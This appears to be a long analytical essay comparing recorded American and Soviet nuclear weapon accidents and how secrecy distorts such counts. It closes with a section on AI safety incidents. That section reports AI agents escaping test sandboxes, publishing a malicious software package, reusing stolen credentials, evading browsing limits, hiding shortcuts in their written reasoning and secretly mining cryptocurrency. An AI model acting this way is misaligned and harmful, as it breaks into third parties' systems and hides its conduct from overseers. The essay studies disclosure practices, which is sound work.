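| Loaded bombers and fighters on the ground | 4 | Apparently unusual outside a crisis | 0 |
| Aircraft on a carrier | 1 | No comparable carriers at the time | 0 |
| Transport aircraft | 3 | Mostly rail instead | 0 |
| Storage buildings | 2 | Yes | 0 |
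| Missiles on land | 3 | Yes, with warheads from the later 1960s | 2 |
| Ships and submarines | 1 | Yes | 3 |
| Total | 32 | | 5 |

The table counts crashes just after take-off as accidents in flight, along with the B-47 that disappeared with two capsules but no bomb. The storage accidents include the July 1956 crash of an unarmed B-47 into a building full of bombs at an overseas base. The single naval entry is the classified event of spring 1968, assumed to be the loss of *Scorpion*. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 25 accidents involving Air Force aircraft, and the table gives the same number if one leaves out the two Navy aircraft and adds the unarmed B-47.

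Removing the top three rows excludes 23 accidents, leaving nine American and five Soviet. The gap shrinks from 27 to four, so different operating practice would account for about 85 percent of the original gap.

Other reasonable choices change the result. If the events of 1983 show that Soviet aircraft often stood loaded, the four ground accidents could be put back, which leaves 13 American accidents. A stricter count could instead also remove the three accidents involving transport aircraft, because Soviet troops mostly used trains. It might also remove the BOMARC, an air defence missile that burned in New Jersey in 1960 while ready to launch within two minutes. Soviet forces apparently did not keep shorter-range weapons in that state. Five American accidents would then remain, the same as the Soviet number. Operating practice therefore accounts for 70 to 100 percent of the recorded gap,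 if Podvig is right about the bombers.

Airborne alert was only a small part of the difference. It accounts for four or five of the 32 American accidents, depending on how one classes the Maryland crash, so the list would have been long without it. The introduction to the official list gives a different impression because it attributes most of the aircraft accidents to airborne alert and ferry or logistics flights combined. Together, the entries and the magazine's account clearly put 12 of the 27 aircraft accidents in those categories. Four others happened on practice missions, and seven entries do not give the purpose of the flight.

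The comparison is also limited because the American figures come from an official list, while the Soviet ones include only the cases historians have heard of. Adding American accidents missing from the official list, such as the storage fire that burned an atomic demolition charge and the four failed Thor launches, would raise the American count from nine to as many as 14. Extending the Soviet count to 1991 would add K-219 and *Komsomolets*, for a total of seven, while the American government acknowledges no accident after 1980. Both counts are so small that one newly discovered case on either side would affect the comparison.

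The more serious limit is that the Soviet count probably omits accidents in storage and transport. For missiles, ships and submarines, where accidents are hardest to hide, the count is four American accidents to five Soviet ones. For storage and transport it is five to none. Trains are probably safer than transport aircraft, because a train with engine trouble can stop. But the Soviet Union stored and moved tens of thousands of weapons for four decades, loading and unloading them at each end of a journey, and it is hard to believe that nothing went wrong. The remaining difference is entirely in storage and transport, which the 12th Main Directorate controlled, and nobody outside the directorate has been able to check its record.

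### Podvig and Schlosser on hidden Soviet accidents

Schlosser expects that many Soviet accidents are still unknown. He told Drollette that he would bet on "a number of Broken Arrows" in the Soviet Union, citing its high rate of industrial accidents. He reasons that a country that has trouble managing complex technology in its factories is more likely to have accidents with its weapons. He makes a similar point in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Eric Schlosser* (2014), saying that the United States has managed its weapons as well as any country and that he worries more about states with less technical skill.

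Podvig's argument is mainly about how often Soviet weapons were exposed to accidents, while Schlosser's is about how often exposure led to one. Both would be right if Soviet crews had fewer occasions for an accident but were more likely to have one each time. The seven known Soviet accidents are also enough to win Schlosser's bet as he worded it. Their actual disagreement is over how many other Soviet accidents there were.

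Schlosser gives no figures for his industrial comparison, and two countries are too few to show that factory safety predicts weapon safety, though the comparison is a reasonable first guess. The American record fits this idea poorly. By Schlosser's own account, the United States was at least as skilled as any other country, yet it has the longest list of known weapon accidents because its bombers still flew with nuclear weapons aboard.

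Podvig would reply that a separate branch of the armed forces held the Soviet weapons and gave priority to safety. But separate, elite organisations can still be dangerous. The Soviet plutonium industry was secret and had priority for the country's resources, yet a waste tank still exploded at Mayak. The Strategic Air Command was also an elite force, and its bombers were involved in most of the accidents on the American list.

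Comparisons of nuclear plants and ships, which are closer to weapons than factories are, give mixed results. Soviet and American nuclear plants had criticality accidents about equally often around 1960, but the Soviet navy's nuclear-powered ships had a worse record of known accidents than Western ones. A general Soviet weakness with technology should have produced a clearer difference between the plants.

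The known accidents happened in the Rocket Forces and the navy, which took over the warheads from the directorate. Schlosser's argument is therefore strongest for the navy, where there is separate evidence of poor fire protection and badly prepared crews, and weakest for the directorate's own stores.

Schlosser and Podvig both think secrecy can cause accidents as well as conceal them. Schlosser says safety usually improves after accidents, especially when the public knows about them. Podvig writes that secrecy between different parts of the nuclear forces makes it harder to learn from mistakes. If they are right, secrecy would have raised the Soviet accident rate while shortening the list of known Soviet accidents.

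Podvig better explains the absence of Soviet bomber crashes, which accounts for most of the difference between the two lists. The explanation requires no assumption about skill, and no known case contradicts it. Schlosser is more likely to be right about loading, storage and transport, where exposure was high and only a few people might have witnessed an accident.

### Readiness against safety

American officials knew that flying armed missions raised the risk of accidents, and several of them put this in writing. Because the missions were a choice, greater exposure doesn't fully excuse the accidents. Still, an air force that flies thousands of armed missions will lose some aircraft, and it seems unfair to call it careless just for having more accidents than one that keeps its bombs locked away.

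In the spring of 1958 a paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, required part of the bomber force to be on continual alert, "fully armed and ready". In February 1959 Carl Carlson's study at Sandia described weapon safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". He thought that absolute safety was an illusion and that some safety had to be given up to have useful weapons. That same month General Power wrote of finding "a point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) aimed its recommendations at a "satisfactory balance" between peacetime safety and operational use.

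Engineers faced the same choice when designing particular weapons. For some weapons on ships, the Navy insisted on a removable part that the weapon could not work without, which the local commander would keep until it was time to fire. Stevens recalled that this arrangement was "intolerable" for missiles on submarines because of the "penalty to readiness".

In 1987 Sandia published an internal history of weapon safety by R. N. Brodie. He concluded that the United States could not claim to take "every action" for safety because of the perceived need to keep weapons assembled and on combat-ready systems. After the accidents of the 1960s, officials had set a limit of one in a million on the yearly risk of an accidental nuclear explosion for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found they could not work out how unsafe some weapons would be in a fire or a crash.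 Senior officials reasoned that more studies and gradual replacement would be enough, since no accident had yet caused a nuclear explosion. Meanwhile, bombers with nuclear weapons stayed on ground alert. In 1990 the defence secretary, Richard Cheney, finally forbade crews to load one of the doubtful weapons, the SRAM missile, onto alert bombers in peacetime.

Power had a serious case for accepting the risk. If armed bombers in the air made a Soviet attack even slightly less likely, they may have saved far more lives than they endangered. They did impress Nikita Khrushchev, who later wrote that about a fifth of the Strategic Air Command's aircraft had been in the air around the clock during the Cuban crisis. But nobody can measure how much war the flights prevented, so the same argument would justify almost any number of accidents. The Department of Defense cited the accidents, the cost, and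 the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack as its reasons for ending the flights in 1968. Those missiles could do much of the same job without keeping hydrogen bombs in the air over Spain and Greenland.

The American safety record therefore includes the decision to fly armed bombers, as well as the skill of the crews and the quality of the switches. By the same standard, the Soviet Union deserves some credit for keeping its bombers unarmed, even though its reasons had little to do with public safety. But at sea it sent nuclear weapons on continuous patrol in submarines prone to fire.

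## Estimating the accidents that never reached the record

Researchers who study terrorism, epidemics and political repression also work with counts that depend on how open each country is, and some have measured how much this distorts comparisons. Their methods can't produce a Soviet accident total, but they help judge how many accidents secrecy could plausibly have hidden.

### When openness makes a country look worse

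Databases of terrorist attacks draw mostly on press reports, so they can miss attacks in countries that censor the press. Drakos and Gofas (2006), in *The Devil You Know but Are Afraid to Face*, complained that scholars kept warning about this bias without tackling it systematically. Drakos (2007), in *The size of under‐reporting bias in recorded transnational terrorist activity*, estimated the shortfall from the way terrorism, press freedom and type of government vary together, and found it "quite sizable". Such an estimate is hard to check, because free countries may attract more attacks as well as report more of them.

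The Covid-19 pandemic was a better test for researchers because many governments kept publishing the total number of deaths from all causes. Whatever the health ministry announced, researchers could roughly estimate the pandemic's death toll from excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict.

Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, compared reported Covid deaths with excess deaths for up to 175 countries. Democracies had reported far more Covid deaths than autocracies, but this difference, which they called a "mirage", mostly disappeared when they used excess deaths. Among countries with capable administrations, democracies had lost fewer people than autocracies, so correcting for under-reporting reversed the ranking.

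Karlinsky and Shayo (2026), in *Manipulation of information in times of crisis*, estimated that 45 to 55 percent of governments had misreported their Covid deaths. The 134 countries in their study reported 5.08 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the actual total was 12.47 million. This is equivalent to an overall recording probability of about 0.41, in the terms used for weapon accidents. A limited ability to diagnose and register deaths could not explain most of the shortfall. The shortfall was larger where governments faced few constraints and in countries with a communist past, but also in countries that held elections during the period.

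A government can understate a count without inventing figures. Neumayer and Plümper (2022) point out in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?* that a narrow definition is enough, such as counting only deaths in hospital. The former commander of the 12th Main Directorate may have relied on a similarly narrow definition when he denied that any Soviet warhead had ever had an accident.

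Closer monitoring can also hide a country's improvement over time. Human rights scores based on the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department barely changed over 35 years. In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) suspected that governments had become less brutal while the monitors had become stricter. He compared two statistical models using data from 1949 to 2010. One assumed that the standard used in the reports stayed the same every year. The other allowed it to change, and used separate records of mass killings and other extreme events as a steady baseline.

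In the second model, respect for human rights improved. Fariss concluded that monitors had looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse. Amnesty, for example, did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although they had been frequent there since the 1960s.

The official American accident total grew in much the same way, from 14 in 1968 to 32 in 1981, mostly because officials searched more files. The Air Force had stopped flying armed patrols in this period, but plotting the announced totals by year would make American weapons appear to be growing more dangerous.

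### Capture–recapture and its conditions

Some researchers estimate missing cases from the overlap between incomplete lists. The method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist catches and marks some fish in a lake, puts them back, and later catches a second batch. If few fish in the second batch have marks, the lake must hold many more fish than the biologist has caught.

Lists of people or events can take the place of the two catches. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* uses the standard formula for two lists:

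N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

The estimated total is N = n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the numbers of events on the two lists and m is the number on both. Suppose one historian finds 20 accidents in memoirs, another finds 15 in foreign intelligence reports, and 10 accidents are on both lists. The second historian has found half of the first one's accidents. If he has also found half of all accidents, the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The lists name 25 different accidents between them, so five are on neither. If only three accidents were on both lists, the estimate would be 100, and 68 would be on neither.

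*Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* applied the method to people killed by the American police in 2015, comparing official death records with The Counted, a list compiled by *The Guardian*. The official system had correctly classified only about 45 percent of the deaths the researchers could match. Official records in an open society can therefore miss more than half of the deaths of a given kind, even when journalists are reporting them.

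The formula works only under four conditions. The population must stay the same between the two counts, as it does for past accidents. Researchers must match the entries correctly, every event must have the same chance of getting onto a given list, and being on one list must not affect an event's chance of being on the other.

American accident lists do not meet the last condition. The Defense Department's 1968 chronology has 12 accidents that the department later accepted, and the Air Force's 1977 release has those 12 among its 26. The formula gives 12 × 26 / 12 = 26, which would mean that the 1977 list was complete. But the list of 32 includes five other accidents that had happened by then. The Air Force presumably knew about the earlier chronology, so the overlap can't be used to estimate how many accidents the Air Force missed.

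Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied this problem in health records, where one agency often refers people to another. They call these people "precaptured" and show that the usual models can then give seriously biased totals. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, the estimated total is too low when being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other, and too high when it makes this less likely.

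Different definitions and poor descriptions also make it hard to match accidents between lists. The 1967 technical letter mixes burned weapons with training bombs, and its early entries have no dates. If a researcher doesn't recognise that the same accident is on both lists, m will be too small and the estimate too large. In the invented example, missing two of the ten matches would raise the estimated total from 30 to 37 or 38.

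There is hardly a second list of Soviet accidents to compare with the first. Podvig's survey and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inventory overlap on the well-known sunken submarines. That overlap cannot be used to estimate how many warheads were dropped in depots, because those accidents were much less likely to appear on either list.

More elaborate models have the same problem. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021), which includes a case study of civilian deaths in the Kosovo war, explains that every such estimate depends on an assumption that the data cannot test. Two models can fit the same lists equally well and give very different totals. The paper advises researchers not to publish an estimate if they can't justify their assumption, which seems the right advice for Soviet weapon accidents.

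### How much would Soviet secrecy have to hide?

Researchers can still test how strong an assumption about secrecy would have to be to change the result. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (Dulce Rubio and Kennedy, 2024) does this kind of test for capture–recapture by calculating how the estimate changes as reality departs from its assumptions. For weapon accidents, it is enough to make the much simpler calculation of how low the Soviet recording probability would have to be for the two countries to have had the same number of accidents.

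Since the number of recorded accidents is the true number multiplied by the recording probability, the totals are equal when:

Soviet recording probability = American recording probability × (recorded Soviet accidents / recorded American accidents)

The table applies this to the 32 American accidents and the five known Soviet ones from 1950 to 1980. It counts an accident as severe if it destroyed the aircraft, missile or vessel. All five Soviet accidents and about 22 of the American ones were severe by this definition. The last three columns give the Soviet probability needed for equal totals if the American probability was 1.0, 0.8 or 0.6.

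| Accidents | American | Soviet | American 1.0 | American 0.8 | American 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Severe | about 22 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Severe, leaving out aircraft | 3 | 5 | impossible | impossible | 1.0 |

If the American list is complete, the Soviet Union would have had to hide 27 of 32 accidents, including about 17 of 22 severe ones, for the two countries' totals to be equal.

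Rates of concealment this high occur. According to the Policy Center for the New South's *Voice, Accountability, and the COVID-19 Death Count*, Russia's excess deaths in 2020 were 6.25 times its reported Covid deaths. If all the excess deaths were from Covid, the recording probability was 0.16, the same as in the first row, but some had other causes. The 1989 review of criticality accidents missed every Soviet plant accident. In June 2008, a historian with Podvig's sources would have known about only two of the five weapon accidents in the table, or 40 percent.

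A Covid death is much easier to disguise than the loss of a submarine, however, since a doctor only has to write a different cause on the certificate. The 17 hidden accidents would also have to be mainly explosions in silos and ports, because most of the severe American accidents involved aircraft, and Soviet bombers apparently did not fly armed except for tests. That would be several times as many such explosions as historians have found. A few more may well have happened, but 17 is hard to believe.

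The last row of the table, which excludes aircraft accidents, shows more severe accidents for the Soviet Union than for the United States, even without assuming that any Soviet accidents were kept secret. The true totals could be equal only if the American record had missed some.

Minor accidents need a different calculation. About ten of the American accidents left the aircraft or missile largely intact, or involved only a storage building, and historians know of no similar Soviet accident. If the Soviet Union also had ten, and each had the same independent chance p of becoming public, the chance that none did would be (1 − p)¹⁰.

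| Chance that each accident becomes public | Chance that all ten stay hidden |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 percent |
| 0.1 | 35 percent |
| 0.2 | 11 percent |
| 0.3 | 3 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.1 percent |

The lack of public reports would be unsurprising if each accident had a 5 or 10 percent chance of becoming public, which seems realistic for a dropped warhead at a closed base. The same secrecy rule also covered all of the directorate's stores, so if one accident there stayed hidden, the others probably did too. This makes the lack of reports even less informative about how many accidents happened.

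For decades, the smallest mishaps, such as a crushed detonator or a dented casing, had almost no chance of reaching the record in either country. Hardly anyone outside the American government knew about most of the 1,000 events in the technical letter before Schlosser obtained it. The lack of similar Soviet stories is therefore not evidence that the Soviets were more careful.

### Errors in both directions

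These calculations assume that all five Soviet accidents happened more or less as described. There are so few cases that if one severe accident turned out to be a rumour, the Soviet probability needed for equal totals would fall from 0.23 to 0.18.

Dramatic stories are also hard to correct when few documents are available. The 1989 estimate of Soviet warheads on the sea floor was almost certainly too high, and two famous Soviet and Russian false alarms have probably been exaggerated. In September 1983 a satellite system reported several American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. He is usually credited with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks others would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway, and finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on it. Even if it had, it would at most have sent a preliminary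 command, which makes it possible to transmit a launch order but does not launch anything.

The second alarm came in January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. A Russian news agency reported that missile defences had shot it down, then withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no such defences in the region. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorising a launch. According to Podvig, no independent expert has confirmed this, and there is some evidence that officials only demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the rocket flew.

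American leaders have done the same. Leitenberg (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History*, notes that Harry Truman claimed to have sent Stalin a direct threat in 1946 over Soviet troops in Iran, though he never sent one.

Leitenberg also gives examples of the opposite mistake. In 1976 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, said that no conflict since the Second World War had led a nuclear power even to consider using its nuclear weapons. By the time Leitenberg wrote, a "wealth of documentation" showed that American officials had often done so. People had mistaken a lack of available documents for restraint, and they could similarly mistake a lack of Soviet records for a lack of accidents.

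### Perrow and Sagan on why accidents happen

Secrecy may also have made accidents more likely. Much of the theory behind this argument comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), though his main subject was technology rather than secrecy. Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have occasional serious accidents, however carefully people run them, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small failures can interact in ways nobody planned for and operators may not understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another so quickly that there is little time or slack to stop the process. Adding safety devices can make matters worse because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

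The Goldsboro crash fits this description well, because the bomber's break-up pulled out the safing pins just as the crew would have. Podvig thinks nuclear command and control also appears to have both of Perrow's properties.

Under Perrow's theory, Soviet storage practice made accidents somewhat less likely. A warhead in a depot and a fuelled missile in a silo miles away are loosely coupled, so a fire in one can't set off the other. The coupling became tighter once warheads stayed on missiles in silos. It was tighter still on submarines, which held missiles, torpedoes, a reactor and the crew inside one hull. Podvig adds that a silo is a much better controlled environment than a submarine's launch tube. If the theory is right, most Soviet accidents should have happened at sea, as most of the known ones did.

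Scott Sagan tested Perrow's ideas and a more hopeful view against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The hopeful view is that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if their leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. Sagan expected this view to do well, because the United States had gone decades without an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war. But he found many more close calls than he had expected, and concluded that Perrow's ideas explained them better.

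His account of the Thule crash shows how a backup can become a hazard. The bomber was watching the early warning radar station there so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether a Soviet attack had destroyed it or only its communications had failed. If the bomber had hit the station and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, which would have looked like a Soviet attack.

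Sagan also explained why organisations often fail to learn from such events. The causes of an accident are usually ambiguous, and people interpret them in ways that protect their own interests. The people who made the mistake often write the report and have good reason to leave things out. Secrecy also keeps other units from hearing about the accident.

Sagan based this argument on American cases, so he did not show that the Soviet Union had a higher accident rate. He came closest to the issue in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, where he argued that governments developing nuclear weapons in secret would have more trouble making them safe, partly because few people could criticise their arrangements. He had newer nuclear states in mind, but the reasoning applies at least as well to the Soviet Union. Soviet officers had every reason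 Sagan identified for playing down mistakes, and no journalist or parliamentary committee was likely to expose them.

### Peurifoy, Stevens and the 1967 letter

American secrecy had similar effects, even among people with access to weapon secrets. Peurifoy worked at Sandia for 39 years, and Stevens was the first head of its nuclear safety department. Schlosser told Drollette that neither man had seen the 1967 technical letter until he showed it to them, that they had never heard of many of the events in it, and that reading it "greatly upset them".

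The two engineers were among the people best placed to act on the letter, because they designed and assessed the devices meant to keep a bomb from going off in an accident. Details of how handlers had crushed detonators or triggered firing sequences would have been directly useful to them. They could miss this information without anyone deliberately hiding it, because one organisation had written the letter for readers who did not include them.

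The example has limits. Sandia did its own accident studies, so Peurifoy and Stevens already knew about many of the worst events, and they may have forgotten a document from about 40 years earlier. It is also unclear whether the letter would have changed any design. But if the engineers in charge of safety could miss a 225-page compilation in the more open country, Soviet designers may well have missed a good deal too.

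The engineers' long campaign over the danger of fire showed that better information alone would not have been enough. Schlosser argues that secrecy leaves officials with "less accountability and less pressure to change". On this view, publicity matters because it makes inaction embarrassing, even when everyone inside already knows about the problem.

### Can a closed organisation learn?

A secretive organisation can still investigate accidents and correct mistakes, and there are signs that the Soviet forces did. The commission that investigated the 1983 false alarm traced it to software that misread the satellite's signals in difficult lighting. The Rocket Forces began monitoring missiles continuously after the silo explosions of 1967, and no later silo explosions are known.

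Criticality accidents at nuclear plants fell tenfold in both countries, although Soviet plants had published nothing about theirs. This is stronger evidence that secrecy does not always prevent learning, particularly when one body, such as the Obninsk institute, can see all the reports.

The Soviet warning system is a less encouraging example. Podvig reports that in March 1979 it treated the path of an American missile used for calibration as real, only 14 months after training data had set off the false alarm about a Chinese attack. The mistakes were similar enough to suggest that the lesson had not fully spread. The Americans did no better in November 1979, when a training scenario appeared on live screens at their warning centre in Colorado as a massive Soviet attack.

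Podvig does not know whether Soviet weapon handlers learned from their accidents. The 12th Main Directorate could have, because it could collect reports from all its depots. The navy's record is worse, since whatever it learned from the fire on K-8 did not keep it from losing two more submarines to fire or explosion.

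## Comparing safety incidents at American and Chinese AI developers

American AI companies have published detailed accounts of their systems breaking into other organisations' computers. Chinese companies have published very few such accounts, although several of the world's leading developers are Chinese. Chinese systems may have had fewer incidents, or the public may not hear about them.

Most of the American cases involve agents, which are AI models that can run commands, visit websites or fill in forms on a computer. An agent can do damage that nobody asked for, so these incidents are more like weapons accidents than a chatbot's wrong answers are.

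### American incidents and how they became public

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes what the company found in 141,006 test runs.

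The tests were hacking exercises in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access. In three incidents, the earliest in April, Claude got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic reached two of them before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

The incident with the longest public account involved Claude Mythos 5. Documents in the exercise told employees of a fictional company to install a software package that did not exist. Claude published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and after failing to find money for a phone number, it found a free email provider that did not require one. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed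 it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get into more of its systems. PyPI's automatic defences detected and removed the package without anyone knowing that an AI model was behind it.

Anthropic learned of these incidents only because it searched its records after a competitor disclosed something similar. An AI company can miss a break-in by its own model for months, and one that never searched its records could have had the same kind of incidents and honestly report none. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covered the story on the day of the announcement, so in this case the press learned of the incidents from the company.

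The first search was also incomplete. In August, while collecting files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found test records it had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported in September that this search had found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

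Finding the same four twice suggests that the list is nearly complete. But the company already knew what it was looking for, and AI did much of the reading both times, so anything that misled one search could also have misled the other.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. In September, it withdrew that judgment and said the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. This correction took six weeks, whereas the public waited about fifty years to learn how serious the Goldsboro crash had been.

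An outside evaluator, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), was the first to report another case, in a 4 August report on its own hacking tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of the 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

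That is about one run in five. In Anthropic's July review, the three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rates differ largely because AISI tested only Mythos 5 and deliberately gave it internet access in every run, whereas Anthropic's total covers every run in which some Claude model could have got online, and many of those models may never have tried. Both figures are correct, but a company could choose whichever total made its rate look better.

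Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious events. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies but did not name them, partly at their request. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the cases had prompted the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic also stopped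 giving models live web access in its internal tests.

One of the agencies soon became known anyway. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Claude had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Even a voluntary report that omits names can give journalists and the people affected enough information to find out more.

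### Mistakes in training

Developers sometimes disclose mistakes that outsiders could hardly have detected. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to see what a model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model admitted to would have overestimated the improvement. The same thing can happen in an organisation that punishes people for reporting their mistakes.

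Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some of the company's runs had also trained on written reasoning by accident. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training because the model was learning to get rewards without doing the tasks. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks during that time. It published these details on 31 August, after the July incidents had drawn attention to its practices.

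In April 2025, Google published a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert called the report "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). Eighteen months later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) ran to more than 90 pages, with sections on outside testing, loss of control and cheating. Anyone who counted the problems in the two reports might think that Google's models had become more dangerous, when Google may only have disclosed more. The American accident total grew in a similar way when officials searched more files.

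### Former staff, lawsuits and federal orders

Former employees and courts have revealed information that companies did not volunteer. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it. OpenAI then said it would not enforce these terms. In October 2025 the company estimated that in a given week 0.15 percent of its users had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning. Steven Adler, who had led product safety work there, pointed out in *The New York Times* that OpenAI had not published earlier figures, so outsiders could not tell whether the problem was getting better.

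In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their complaint quoted long passages from his conversations with ChatGPT and alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The complaint is one side's account, and the plaintiffs chose what to quote, but without the lawsuit the public would probably not have seen any of this material.

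Federal agencies can also demand records. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent company and Meta, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. These orders work much like subpoenas. The answers go to the agency first, and the public may wait years for a summary.

### What Chinese developers and regulators publish

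Chinese organisations publish more about AI safety than Soviet ones did about weapon accidents, but most of it concerns plans and tests. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing severe risks. The laboratory also tested models from both countries for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks, and placed all the recent ones below its "red lines". In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued the second version of a non-binding national AI safety framework, which discusses the loss of human control over AI.

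DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of an OpenAI model from May 2024, and said that safety improved when a separate filtering system checked the conversations. DeepSeek also reported rewarding R1 for keeping its written reasoning in one language. Anthropic tries hard to avoid any training on written reasoning and reports it as a fault when it happens, whereas DeepSeek described this mild form of it as part of its normal method. As with the dented Terrier warhead, whether this counts as an incident depends on whose rules one applies.

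Chinese researchers have disclosed at least one serious failure. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team linked to Alibaba, describes the training of an agent called ROME. Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an ordinary break-in, but traced the activity to the agent. Without being asked, ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

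This event is at least as striking as most of those in Anthropic's October report, but it gets only a short passage in a long paper on training methods. Foreign journalists seem not to have reported it until March 2026. Readers of Chinese technical papers may find other AI incidents, much as Medvedev found evidence of the Mayak disaster in Soviet scientific papers. The ROME team was more open than the Soviet scientists, since it said plainly what had happened.

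Outsiders have found at least one failure at a Chinese developer without relying on the company to disclose it. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, discovered that DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz warned the company. This was an ordinary security mistake, not misbehaviour by a model.

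Chinese regulators mostly publish totals. In June 2025 China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, announced the first results of a campaign against the misuse of AI. The agency had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. It named a few platforms but said little about what had gone wrong with individual products.

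Courts are another source. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court publicised the case of a man who had sued over a chatbot's false information about a university. The chatbot had promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court decided that the promise did not bind the company and dismissed the claim.

Chinese developers have apparently published nothing like Anthropic's review of its past tests. They may not have done such a review, or they may have done one and not published the results. They may also have run fewer tests of this kind and so had fewer chances to see an incident.

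### Duties to report

California, the European Union and China all require AI developers to report some incidents, but to officials and not to the public.

| Place | What developers have to report | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, catastrophic harm, some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | A yearly anonymous summary from 2027 |
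| European Union | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or rights, major disruption of infrastructure | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | No routine publication |
| China | Cybersecurity incidents above a set size, illegal content from generative AI | 1 to 4 hours for the cybersecurity incidents | No routine publication |

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, defines a critical incident narrowly, and Anthropic's July incidents probably did not meet the definition. Nobody was hurt, nobody stole a model, and the clause on deception covers only models that deceive their own developer in ways that raise the risk of a catastrophe. If so, the law did not require Anthropic to disclose the incidents. The most informative American disclosures of 2026 were therefore probably voluntary, and a company under more commercial or legal pressure might stop making them.

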